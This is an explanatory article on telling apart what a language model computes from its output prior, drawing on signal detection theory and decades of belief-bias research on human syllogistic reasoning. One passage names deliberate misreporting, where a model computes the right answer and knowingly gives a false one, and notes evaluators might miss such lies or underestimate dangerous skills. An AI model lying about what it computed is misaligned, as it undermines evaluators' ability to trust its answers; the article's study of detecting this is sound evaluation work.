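# Separating what a language model computes from what its output prior favours

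## What is the difference between what a model computes and what it tends to say?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. After this further training, it still works by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far, and picking one. It may give a wrong answer because it computed nothing useful about the question, or because it computed the right answer but produced a different one, since training left it with a standing preference for certain words, labels or claims. These two cases look the same from the outside. Evaluators, the researchers who test models for ability and safety, use methods from psychology, statistics and the direct inspection of neural networks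 to tell them apart.

### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, the model holds one list for each position in the text, called the hidden state at that position. Each layer adds something to the hidden state, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in equations. Each layer also has a component called attention, which lets a position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. The answer comes from the hidden state at the last position, after the last layer. When a question comes after a passage, information about the passage can therefore reach the answer only through the positions that follow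 the passage, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*.

The model multiplies its final hidden state by a large table of weights, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the next step as sampling a token from these probabilities. Many evaluations instead take the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

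Researchers call the step from hidden state to answer the readout. If the model may only reply YES or NO, its greedy answer depends on the logit margin, which is the YES score minus the NO score. The answer is YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that this margin measures the final hidden state along a single direction. The hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, but the answer depends on one quantity computed from them. The model can therefore contain a good deal of information about the right answer that doesn't affect its output. Researchers call such information latent knowledge when it can be recovered, and they look for it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property such as truth from hidden states.

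### Three forms of output prior

An output prior is a model's tendency to favour some answers regardless of the evidence in the question. The model may favour a particular word or number, an answer label, or a plausible claim.

The difference is easiest to see when a model gives a common word or number instead of the correct one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to count the letters in a list. It answered 30 both for a list of 30 letters and for a list of 29. The number 30 appears much more often than 29 in ordinary writing. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. They asked Llama 3, Meta's open model, to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model wrote out all seven letters correctly,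 i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then gave the decoded word as "infield".

A preference for an answer label, such as YES, is a preference about the form of the reply. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES every time, though only half the conclusions followed. Larger models also favour one label, but less completely. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences about what is probable, possible or certain. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is Yes and questions whose correct answer is No, and took the lower of the two as its score. A model that always gives the same reply therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5.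 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.455. The experimenters switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the scores measure quick answers rather than the best these models can do.

Psychologists call the preference for plausible claims belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. "All whales breathe air; all mammals breathe air; therefore all whales are mammals" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Villuri and colleagues worried that false conclusions in their logic test might be detectable because they sounded odd, so they built a second test in which plausibility could not help. In this test, an ant walks across a grid, and the model must judge whether a statement about where it ends up is true. Every false endpoint was the true endpoint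 of some other walk, and a classifier that saw only the stated endpoint performed exactly at chance.

A model's preference for an answer word is easy to confuse with a preference for accepting or rejecting a claim. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in opposite directions, for instance whether they agreed that a clause was valid and whether they disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whichever verdict it expresses, but the counts better fit a lean towards rejecting the claim. Answering "no" to the disagreeing question endorses the claim, so a lean towards "no" should have produced more endorsements than a neutral question that named both options. Instead, all five models endorsed the claims less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, endorsements fell from 2,915 with the neutral question to 1,390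 with the disagreeing one.

Evaluators need to measure each model's prior, because they can't reliably guess which answer it favours. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high setting, was wrong in 8.8% of cases when the wrong candidate was the less famous person, and in 4.6% when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One might have expected the opposite, that a model confusing two people would settle on the more famous one.

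### When a prior is right and when it is an error

Favouring common answers is often correct. A reader who meets a smudged word that could be "the" or "thy" should guess "the". McCoy and colleagues put the general argument in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining expectations with evidence. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output),

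where the first factor measures how well the output fits the input and the second how common the output is in general. When several outputs fit about equally well, the second factor ought to decide.

When the context gives language models little information, their predictions tend to move toward the raw frequencies of words in the training text, which is a sensible default. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, gave Llama 3.2 3B the words "we can find the" after openings that ranged from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". The vaguer the opening, the closer the predictions were to those frequencies. Shuffling the words of a passage, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sense, also kept the models' predictions close to them.

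When a model counts a list of 29 letters, only one answer is correct. P(input | output) should be zero for every other number, so it should not matter how common 30 is. McCoy and colleagues argue that the prior still affects the answer because a network's estimate of the fit is never perfect. Wrong answers keep a little probability, and the prior favours the common ones. The effect can be large. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is identical.

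### A worked example

The competition between prior and evidence is easiest to follow in log-odds. The odds of one answer against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, in units called nats. Zero means even odds, and each further nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In these units Bayes' rule is a sum:

log-odds of the answer = log-odds from the prior + log-odds from the evidence

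Suppose a model is counting a list of 29 letters, and the only possible answers are 29 and 30. The prior favours 30 by 3 nats, or about 20 to 1, while the model's evidence from the list favours 29 by 2 nats, or about 7 to 1. Together they favour 30 by 3 − 2 = 1 nat, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A model that samples its answers will therefore write 30 nearly three times in four, and one that decodes greedily will write it every time. On the evidence alone, 29 would have a probability of 0.88.

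The evidence still raises the probability of 29 from 0.05 to 0.27. If a list really has 30 letters and the evidence favours 30 by 2 nats, the margin for 30 is 5 nats instead of 1. The greedy answer is 30 for both lists, but the margin is larger for the list that really has 30 letters. The prior sets a threshold of 3 nats that the evidence for 29 must exceed before the answer changes. This threshold is independent of sensitivity, which is how well the evidence separates the two kinds of list.

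The modelling assumption that prior and evidence add up in this way has some support as a description of behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025) used the same sum to predict how often Llama 3.1 8B would answer in line with an assigned personality, as they varied the number of example answers in the prompt and the strength of a direct change to its hidden states. On data held back from the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. But a formula can predict a network's behaviour even if the network does not store the prior and the evidence in separate places, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly make no claim that it does. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, 2026) call their additive model a surrogate,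 meaning a summary of the language model's behaviour. To estimate the prior, they ask which alphabet shift produced a string of random letters. No answer is better than another, so they treat any preference that remains as the prior. The three small models they tested each had a different, uneven prior.

The weights in the sum may also vary. Liu and colleagues found that a model's scores split into a part that tracks word frequency and a part that depends on the context. They also found that the weight on the frequency part falls as the context becomes more informative. If that weight were one half in the counting example, the prior would contribute 1.5 nats and 29 would score highest. Laubrock tested how heavily models weigh a prior stated in words by telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts they were shown came from an AI. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by 2.77 nats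 between the two prompts. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, shifted less, and most models with further training shifted more.

### Four explanations of a wrong answer

A model that answers a question wrongly may have computed no verdict at all. In the ant test, when the walks were too long for the model to follow, neither its margins nor a probe of its hidden states separated true endpoints from false ones much better than chance. The prior then determines the answer by default. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a related case, in which the question's wording is strongly associated with the wrong answer. Removing the prior would not help there, because the evidence itself is misleading.

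Alternatively, the model computed the verdict but the prior outweighed it, as in the counting example. This also happened with the Qwen model that always answered YES. In 89% of random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its margin was higher for the valid one. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on a single word. In a problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, Llama 3.2 3B wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the host and got the wrong result. Just before the comma, the word "invited", which leads to counting the host, had a probability of 16%, behind the comma and the word "and", which are both more frequent. When the researchers cut the frequency part of the scores to 65% of its strength, "invited" came first and the model reached the right answer.

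A verdict that a model has computed may also fail to reach its answer because the readout misses or reverses it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that answers can be decodable from a model's middle layers even when the model finally selects different ones. Laubrock tested the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, and found that for statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", a probe separated true from false perfectly, but the model's own scores tended to rank the false statements as truer. A fixed preference for one answer cannot cause this reversal, since it shifts every statement's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

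The remaining explanation is that the model worked out the right answer, could have given it, and knowingly gave a false one because that served some end. Only this explanation amounts to lying. The other three, in which the model's verdict is absent, outweighed or misread, require no intent to mislead.

It matters in practice which explanation is correct. Villuri and colleagues argue that a misplaced threshold can be corrected with a single number, that a verdict the readout misses can be recovered only with access to the model's internal states, and that an absent verdict cannot be recovered. None of these repairs addresses a model that misreports on purpose. An evaluator who mistakes an outweighed verdict for a missing one will underestimate what the model can do, which is a serious mistake if the test was for a dangerous skill. Evaluators will also accuse models with misplaced thresholds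 of lying if they treat every gap between hidden states and answers as deception, and may miss a lie if they attribute every gap to a threshold. A single wrong answer is compatible with all four explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs many questions with known answers and a scoring method that separates the quality of the evidence from the model's readiness to give a particular answer.

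## How do psychologists separate reasoning ability from a tendency to agree?

A person may call an argument valid because the logic holds or because the conclusion sounds true. Psychologists who study belief bias have developed several methods for separating these two influences, but they have long disagreed about which method to trust.

### Logic against belief

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) introduced the standard experiment in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. The experiment uses syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion about two categories from two premises. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. They independently varied whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable, which gave four kinds of argument.

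| Argument | Conclusion | First premise | Second premise | Share of people accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are inexpensive | .92 |
| Valid, unbelievable | Some cigarettes are not addictive | No addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are inexpensive | .46 |
| Invalid, believable | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are inexpensive | .92 |
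| Invalid, unbelievable | Some cigarettes are not addictive | No cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are inexpensive | .08 |

The first argument is valid because an inexpensive addictive thing can't be a cigarette, and the second premise guarantees that such things exist. The third has the same conclusion but is invalid, because its premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

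The participants were 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Each read four short passages on different current affairs topics, one for each kind of argument, with the premises placed among other sentences. The students were told to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

Both logic and belief affected the answers. The students accepted 69% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones. They accepted 92% of the believable conclusions and only 27% of the unbelievable ones. Logic also seemed to matter more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Psychologists measure this with the interaction index, which is the difference between two differences:

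(valid unbelievable − invalid unbelievable) − (valid believable − invalid believable)

Here the index is (.46 − .08) − (.92 − .92) = .38. For decades, psychologists took a positive index to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. The index was central to theories of deductive reasoning for more than thirty years (Hayes, Heit and Rotello, 2014, *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*).

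Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compared two explanations for the effect in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evans and colleagues had already suggested versions of both, along with a more mundane explanation based on their materials. Other students had rated the true-sounding conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the false-sounding ones averaged only about a point below its middle. Belief may therefore have counted less against the valid arguments than it did in favour of the invalid ones.

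All of these explanations rely on the index, and so assume that a gap of .38 between valid and invalid arguments shows more ability than a gap of zero, even though people said yes far more often in one condition than in the other.

### Evidence and thresholds

Signal detection theory does not make this assumption. Psychologists had long used it to study perception and memory, where people must decide whether they heard a faint tone or have seen a word before. Applied to syllogisms, it assumes that each argument gives a person some amount of evidence that it is valid, called argument strength. Valid arguments tend to be stronger than invalid ones, but strength varies within each class, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The person accepts an argument when its strength exceeds a threshold.

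Two rates then describe a person's answers. The hit rate is the share of valid arguments that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invalid arguments that the person accepts. Each rate is the part of a distribution that lies above the threshold:

hit rate = Φ((μ_V − τ) / σ_V)

false-alarm rate = Φ((μ_I − τ) / σ_I)

In these formulas, μ_V and σ_V are the mean and standard deviation of strength for valid arguments, μ_I and σ_I are the same quantities for invalid ones, and τ is the threshold. Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. Lowering τ raises both rates because the person becomes more willing to call any argument valid, a tendency psychologists call response bias. Moving the two distributions further apart increases sensitivity, raising the hit rate relative to the false-alarm rate.

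If the two distributions have the same spread, a single pair of rates is enough to calculate sensitivity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z reverses Φ, turning a proportion back into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The result, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The threshold cancels in the subtraction because it shifts both terms by the same amount. A separate measure, c, describes the threshold and is lower for people who say yes more readily. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, give it as c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2.

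### Equal ability, unequal differences

Suppose a group accepts 75% of valid arguments and 25% of invalid ones when the conclusions are unbelievable. When the conclusions are believable, it accepts 91% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones. The raw difference between the valid and invalid acceptance rates is .50 for unbelievable conclusions and .41 for believable ones, so the interaction index is .09 and the group seems to reason worse about believable conclusions.

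The calculation of d' gives a different result:

- Unbelievable: z(.75) − z(.25) = 0.67 − (−0.67) = 1.35
- Believable: z(.91) − z(.50) = 1.34 − 0 = 1.34

The two sensitivities are equal apart from rounding, and only the threshold differs. If the mean strength of invalid arguments is set to zero, the threshold is 0.67 for unbelievable conclusions and 0 for believable ones.

The raw difference changes because the tails of a bell curve are thin. Suppose d' stays at 1.35 and the group becomes so lenient that its threshold falls to −1. It then accepts 84% of the invalid arguments and 99% of the valid ones, a difference of .15. If it becomes very strict, with a threshold of 1.5, it accepts 7% and 44%, a difference of .37. A researcher who relied on raw differences would infer four levels of reasoning ability, even though the group's ability stayed the same.

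Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that a larger sample only makes the false conclusion look more certain, because the error lies in the measure. Hayes and colleagues explain that memory researchers used to make the same mistake when they "corrected" recognition scores by subtracting false alarms from hits.

### The original table reconsidered

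Measured by d', belief still had a very large effect on reasoning in the first experiment by Evans and colleagues. For believable conclusions, d' was z(.92) − z(.92) = 0, which means no sensitivity to logic. For unbelievable conclusions, it was z(.46) − z(.08) = −0.10 + 1.41, or about 1.3.

But the table can't support that conclusion by itself. Each student judged only one argument of each kind, so the rates describe the group, and nobody can calculate d' for any individual. The estimate for believable conclusions is also imprecise, because when a proportion is close to 1, a small change in it makes a large change in z. A group with a d' of 1.3 and a false-alarm rate of .92 would accept 99.7% of the valid arguments, which in a group of 24 means everyone. In the experiment, 22 of the 24 did, so the difference between "no ability" and "the same ability as before" depends on two students' answers.

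Pooling data from different people can also distort measured sensitivity. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues imagine two people who both have a d' of 1. One is strict, with a hit rate of .31 and a false-alarm rate of .07. The other is lenient, with rates of .84 and .50. Their average rates, .57 and .28, give a d' of only .76. If people's thresholds vary more for one kind of conclusion than for the other, pooling can create a difference in sensitivity that no individual has, or hide a real one.

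The simple formula also assumes that strength varies equally among valid and invalid arguments. If it varies more among the valid ones, d' is too high when people are strict and too low when they are lenient. Suppose valid arguments have a mean strength of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and invalid ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives a d' of 1.33, and a threshold of 0 gives a d' of 1.00, although the distributions are the same.

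A single pair of distributions would reproduce all four rates in Evans's table exactly, with belief moving only the threshold, if the standard deviation for valid arguments were 1.87 times that for invalid arguments. Later researchers have estimated smaller ratios, so this difference in spread is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but we can't rule it out from the four rates alone.

### Using the whole curve

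To check the assumption about spread, researchers need to observe the same people at several thresholds. They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A person who can't tell valid from invalid arguments produces points on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Greater sensitivity bends the curve towards the upper left corner. A change in threshold only moves the person along the same curve.

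Researchers can use confidence ratings to get several thresholds at once. Participants might answer on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". The researcher first counts only the "very sure valid" answers as acceptances, which is equivalent to a very strict threshold. Including the next most confident answers gives a second point on the curve. Continuing down the six-point scale gives five thresholds and therefore five points.

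The shape of the curve shows whether the two spreads are equal. With equal spreads, the curve is symmetrical about the line from the upper left to the lower right corner. With unequal spreads, it is lopsided, and researchers replace d' with a measure that takes both standard deviations into account:

d_a = √2 × (μ_V − μ_I) / √(σ_V² + σ_I²)

When both standard deviations equal 1, this is the same as d'.

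The area under the ROC curve (AUC), another measure of sensitivity, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid argument is stronger than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. With a d' of 1.35 and equal spreads, the AUC is about 0.83. The margins of the Qwen model that always answered YES have an AUC of 0.89.

Researchers can also estimate the area under the curve directly with a forced-choice task. They show a person one valid and one invalid argument side by side and ask which is valid. A general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help, because exactly one of them is valid. If the person picks the argument that seems stronger, the proportion of correct choices equals the area. But the two arguments must be matched for believability, or belief may still influence the choice.

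### Two rivals that draw straight lines

Signal detection theory treats evidence as a matter of degree. A multinomial processing tree treats reasoning as a series of all-or-nothing steps, each with its own probability. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, used such a model to separate reasoning from response bias. In a simple version, a person detects that a valid argument is valid with probability D_V and accepts it. If detection fails, the person guesses "valid" with probability g. For invalid arguments, the person detects invalidity with probability D_I and otherwise guesses in the same way. This gives:

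hit rate = D_V + (1 − D_V) × g

false-alarm rate = (1 − D_I) × g

Belief could affect reasoning by changing the detection probabilities, or it could affect response bias by changing g. As g rises, the two rates move along a straight line instead of a curve.

Klauer and colleagues found that the usual experiment gives too little data to choose between theories. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, for example, 64 students accepted 86% of valid and 66% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 62% and 13% of those with unbelievable ones. The tree reproduces these rates if belief only biases guessing, raising the guessing rate from .13 to .68, while detection stays the same for both kinds of conclusion (D_V = .56, D_I = .03). It reproduces them equally well if belief has a large effect on reasoning, with people detecting 20% of believable and 49% of unbelievable arguments,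 whether valid or invalid.

Process dissociation is an older rival. Larry Jacoby developed it in the early 1990s to separate deliberate recollection from automatic influences on memory. The idea is to compare a situation in which both processes favour the same response with one in which they favour opposite responses. In Jacoby's memory experiments, people completed word fragments. In one condition they tried to use words they had studied earlier, and in the other they tried to avoid them. If recollection succeeds with probability R, and an automatic influence produces the studied word with probability A whenever recollection fails, then:

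rate when trying to use studied words = R + (1 − R) × A

rate when trying to avoid them = (1 − R) × A

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives R. Dividing the second by (1 − R) gives A.

In a belief-bias experiment, logic replaces recollection and belief replaces the automatic influence. For believable conclusions, logic and belief agree when the argument is valid and conflict when it isn't. The estimate of R is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same raw difference used in the interaction index. The method also gives a separate estimate of belief's influence, but its estimate of reasoning depends on the same straight-line assumption. In the example with equal d', the estimates of R are .50 and .41, so the method shows a difference in reasoning where signal detection theory shows none.

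Here is what each method makes of the four rates from Evans's second experiment:

| Method | How hits and false alarms must covary | Estimate for believable conclusions | Estimate for unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, or R in process dissociation | Straight line with slope 1 | .20 | .49 |
| d' | Symmetrical curve | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Tree with the same detection for both | Straight line of any slope | D_V = .56, D_I = .03 | D_V = .56, D_I = .03 |
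| Signal detection with unequal spreads and the same distributions for both | Lopsided curve | d_a = 1.10 | d_a = 1.10 |

Every row describes the same experiment, but belief changes people's ability to reason in the first two rows and only their readiness to say yes in the last two. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurement model. In *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018) point out more generally that every measure of sensitivity rests on an assumption about how hits and false alarms vary together. Researchers have to test that assumption before using the measure to compare conditions.

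In the earlier example, a straight line and a curve both pass through (.25, .75) and (.50, .91), where the first number in each pair is the false-alarm rate and the second is the hit rate. A third point is needed to tell them apart. At a false-alarm rate of .07, the hit rate would be about .63 on the line but .44 on the curve. The debate over belief bias therefore came to focus on the shape of the ROC.

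### Does belief change reasoning or only the threshold?

Klauer and colleagues made up for the shortage of data by varying both the arguments and people's readiness to call them "valid". They concluded that belief affects both reasoning and responding.

Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this in 2010. In three experiments, people judged syllogisms and then rated their confidence. The ROCs were curved, whereas the interaction index and the multinomial tree both imply straight lines. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions also seemed to fall on a single curve. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief only shifts the threshold, and that the difference in reasoning that theorists had tried to explain for decades was an artefact of the index.

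Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that a curved ROC from confidence ratings doesn't refute a tree model. A person may detect that an argument is valid and still choose a low confidence rating, so the way people use the scale can curve the ROC. They argued that the ROC is straight when people only answer "valid" or "invalid", as in most of the older experiments. Their revised tree model fitted Dube and colleagues' data somewhat better than the signal detection model did, and it again showed an effect of belief on reasoning. Dube and colleagues answered that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible. They supported this with simulations, generating data from known models and checking which model fitted the data best.

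A better fit is weak evidence for a model that can accommodate more patterns than its rival. But the simulations don't show that the signal detection model is true. Both sides had also analysed data pooled across people, and Trippas, Kellen and colleagues suspected that pooling had distorted the curves.

One illustration of the problem uses two kinds of valid argument: half are easy, with a mean strength of 3, and half are hard, with a mean strength of 1. Every distribution has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who pools the arguments would hope to recover a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but the best-fitting values are 1.88 and 1.32. The pooled curve looks lopsided even though the curve for each kind of argument is symmetrical. Pooling able and less able people has the same effect.

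Trippas and colleagues avoided this in their meta-analysis by using a hierarchical model, which estimates values for each person, each form of syllogism and each study, as well as how much those values vary. They applied it to the original answers of 993 people in 22 studies, all of which had used a six-point confidence scale.

The curves were close to symmetrical. The estimated ratio of the two standard deviations was 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, and both uncertainty ranges included 1. When the researchers left differences between people out of the model, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its range excluded 1. This explains why earlier teams had found lopsided curves. Researchers can therefore reanalyse old experiments that did not collect confidence ratings, provided they still have the individual answers and model the differences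 between people.

Sensitivity was nearly the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions, with a d_a of .62 and .67 respectively. A negligible difference, defined as less than .01 in either direction, was about seven times more probable after seeing the data than before. So, on average, Dube and colleagues appear to have been right that belief mainly affects the threshold.

The sample of studies was less diverse than its size suggests. Of the 22 datasets, 21 came from Trippas or from Heit, Rotello and their colleagues, and 21 of the 22 used only 16 forms of syllogism. The hierarchical model also assumes signal detection theory. That theory described the ratings well, but Trippas and colleagues didn't fit a rival tree model to the same data.

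### Evidence from forced choice

Confidence ratings might change how people make decisions, so Trippas and colleagues tested the symmetry of the ROC without them. They gave 125 people recruited online a forced-choice task. In half of the task, people had to find the one valid argument among up to three invalid ones, and in the other half, the one invalid argument among up to three valid ones. If the ROC is symmetrical, people should be equally good at both, whatever the exact shape of the distributions.

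People were about equally good at finding the valid argument and the invalid one. With two arguments to choose from, they found the valid one 64% of the time and the invalid one 60%. With three, both figures were 43%, and with four, they were 38% and 34%. The result supports the simple d' formula. It isn't direct evidence about belief, because the arguments used letters instead of meaningful categories.

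*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no belief bias in two experiments in which people saw two complete syllogisms side by side and chose the valid one. In a third experiment, people could view only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. So removing the influence of the threshold didn't remove every effect of belief. Whether belief changes reasoning seems to depend partly on how people can inspect the arguments, and an average over ordinary experiments may miss this.

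### Is a lower threshold the same as stronger evidence?

If sensitivity is the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions, people may be lowering their threshold for the believable ones. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, point out that belief could instead make both valid and invalid arguments feel stronger, which would move both distributions up while the threshold stayed in place. The two accounts predict the same hits and false alarms, because these depend only on the distance between the threshold and the distributions. Researchers who call the effect response bias have usually fixed the position of the distributions in advance, which rules out the second account by assumption.

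The counting example has the same ambiguity. A model that adds 3 nats to the score for 30 gives the same answers as one that needs 3 more nats of evidence before it answers 29. The distinction matters for explaining where in the process belief affects the answer, but not for measuring sensitivity, since d' is the same in both cases.

Singmann and Kellen also found the threshold account implausible. In most experiments, believable and unbelievable conclusions appear in random order, so people would have to move their threshold from one question to the next. Memory research suggests that people often don't do this.

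Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tested the two accounts by varying whether people saw both believable and unbelievable conclusions or only one kind. In their first experiment, 38 students judged both kinds. In the second, 40 students judged only believable conclusions and 39 judged only unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if belief merely strengthens every argument, each group should set its threshold to suit the arguments it sees, and the difference between the groups should disappear. But the believable group still accepted more arguments, 82% of valid and 58% of invalid ones, compared with 75% and 34% in the other group.

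This favours the threshold account only if people adjust their threshold to the arguments in front of them. All the students had first practised on four abstract problems. If they set their threshold during practice and kept it, stronger believable arguments would produce the same difference between the groups.

The second experiment also shows how much the choice of model matters. The simple formula gives a d' of 0.71 for the believable group and 1.09 for the unbelievable group, which looks like an effect of believability on reasoning. Stephens and colleagues used a fuller model that also accounted for the confidence ratings and for noise between a person's answer and their rating. Requiring equal sensitivity in the two groups did not worsen that model's fit, but requiring equal thresholds made it much worse.

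### Differences that averages hide

Some people can show a real effect even when the average effect is zero. Trippas and colleagues re-examined one large study in which 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and people must work out how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. The tempting answer is 5 days, but the correct answer is 100.

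The researchers classed the 111 people who solved at least one problem as analytic and the other 71 as intuitive. Analytic people had a d' of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, so they reasoned better about conclusions they disbelieved. Intuitive people's values, 0.49 and 0.55, did not clearly differ. Analytic people may search for counterexamples when a conclusion strikes them as false, while intuitive people may find false-sounding material harder to work with. Trippas and colleagues call the pattern far from clear-cut, and a split based on three questions is crude.

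Belief also affected accuracy in earlier work described in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, but only when people with higher cognitive ability were given complex syllogisms and unlimited time. The 2014 study of fluency by Trippas and colleagues estimated d_a separately for each of 76 students and found higher average sensitivity for unbelievable conclusions (.76) than for believable ones (.57). The claim that belief bias is only response bias therefore holds better as a description of the average person than as a rule about everyone.

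Averaging over different kinds of argument can be just as misleading. In *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT*, Trippas, Verde and colleagues (2014) studied inferences from "if" statements such as "If healthy foods are cheaper, then more people will eat healthy foods." Some inferences affirm one part of the statement. Given that the foods are cheaper, it is valid to conclude that more people will eat them, but given that more people eat them, it is invalid to conclude that they are cheaper. Other inferences deny one part. Given that fewer people eat the foods, it is valid to conclude that they aren't cheaper, but given that they aren't cheaper, it is invalid to conclude that fewer people will eat them.

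When the researchers pooled all four inferences, the ROC was a straight line close to chance, which seemed to contradict signal detection theory. When they separated the affirming inferences from the denying ones, both ROCs were curved. The affirming curve lay well above the diagonal, but the denying curve lay below it because people accepted the invalid denying inference more readily than the valid one. Pooling had made people look weak at the whole task by combining good performance on the affirming inferences with systematic errors on the denying ones.

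## How is a model's preference for certain answer options measured and corrected?

Psychologists have to infer a person's evidence from yes-or-no answers and confidence ratings. Evaluators with access to a language model's probabilities can read the logit margin for every question and draw the whole ROC curve without asking for ratings. They can also estimate the model's output prior and subtract it.

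### Signal detection without repeated trials

A person who hears the same faint tone twice may say yes once and no once, and signal detection theory attributes this difference to noise in the evidence. A model that decodes greedily gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so its bell curves describe how the evidence varies from one question to the next. Some valid arguments produce a larger margin for YES than others, and the hit rate is the share of valid arguments whose margin is above zero.

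The values of d', c and AUC depend on the questions as well as the model. Adding harder questions lowers d' even though the model hasn't changed. The threshold, c, also depends on the prompt. When Laubrock manipulated response bias, c shifted in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to move, and d' changed reliably in only 3.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their threshold for choosing an option. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call an external tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (.65 and .64), the average of their accuracy on questions that need the tool and on questions that don't. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most questions, including many that didn't need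 it.

### Why calibration error is not enough

Many evaluators report expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

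A high ECE is just as ambiguous. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that training Gemma 3 12B to follow instructions raised its ECE from .02 to .53, while accuracy fell only from 42.4% to 39.8%. The model became far too confident, but we can't tell from these figures whether it also got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

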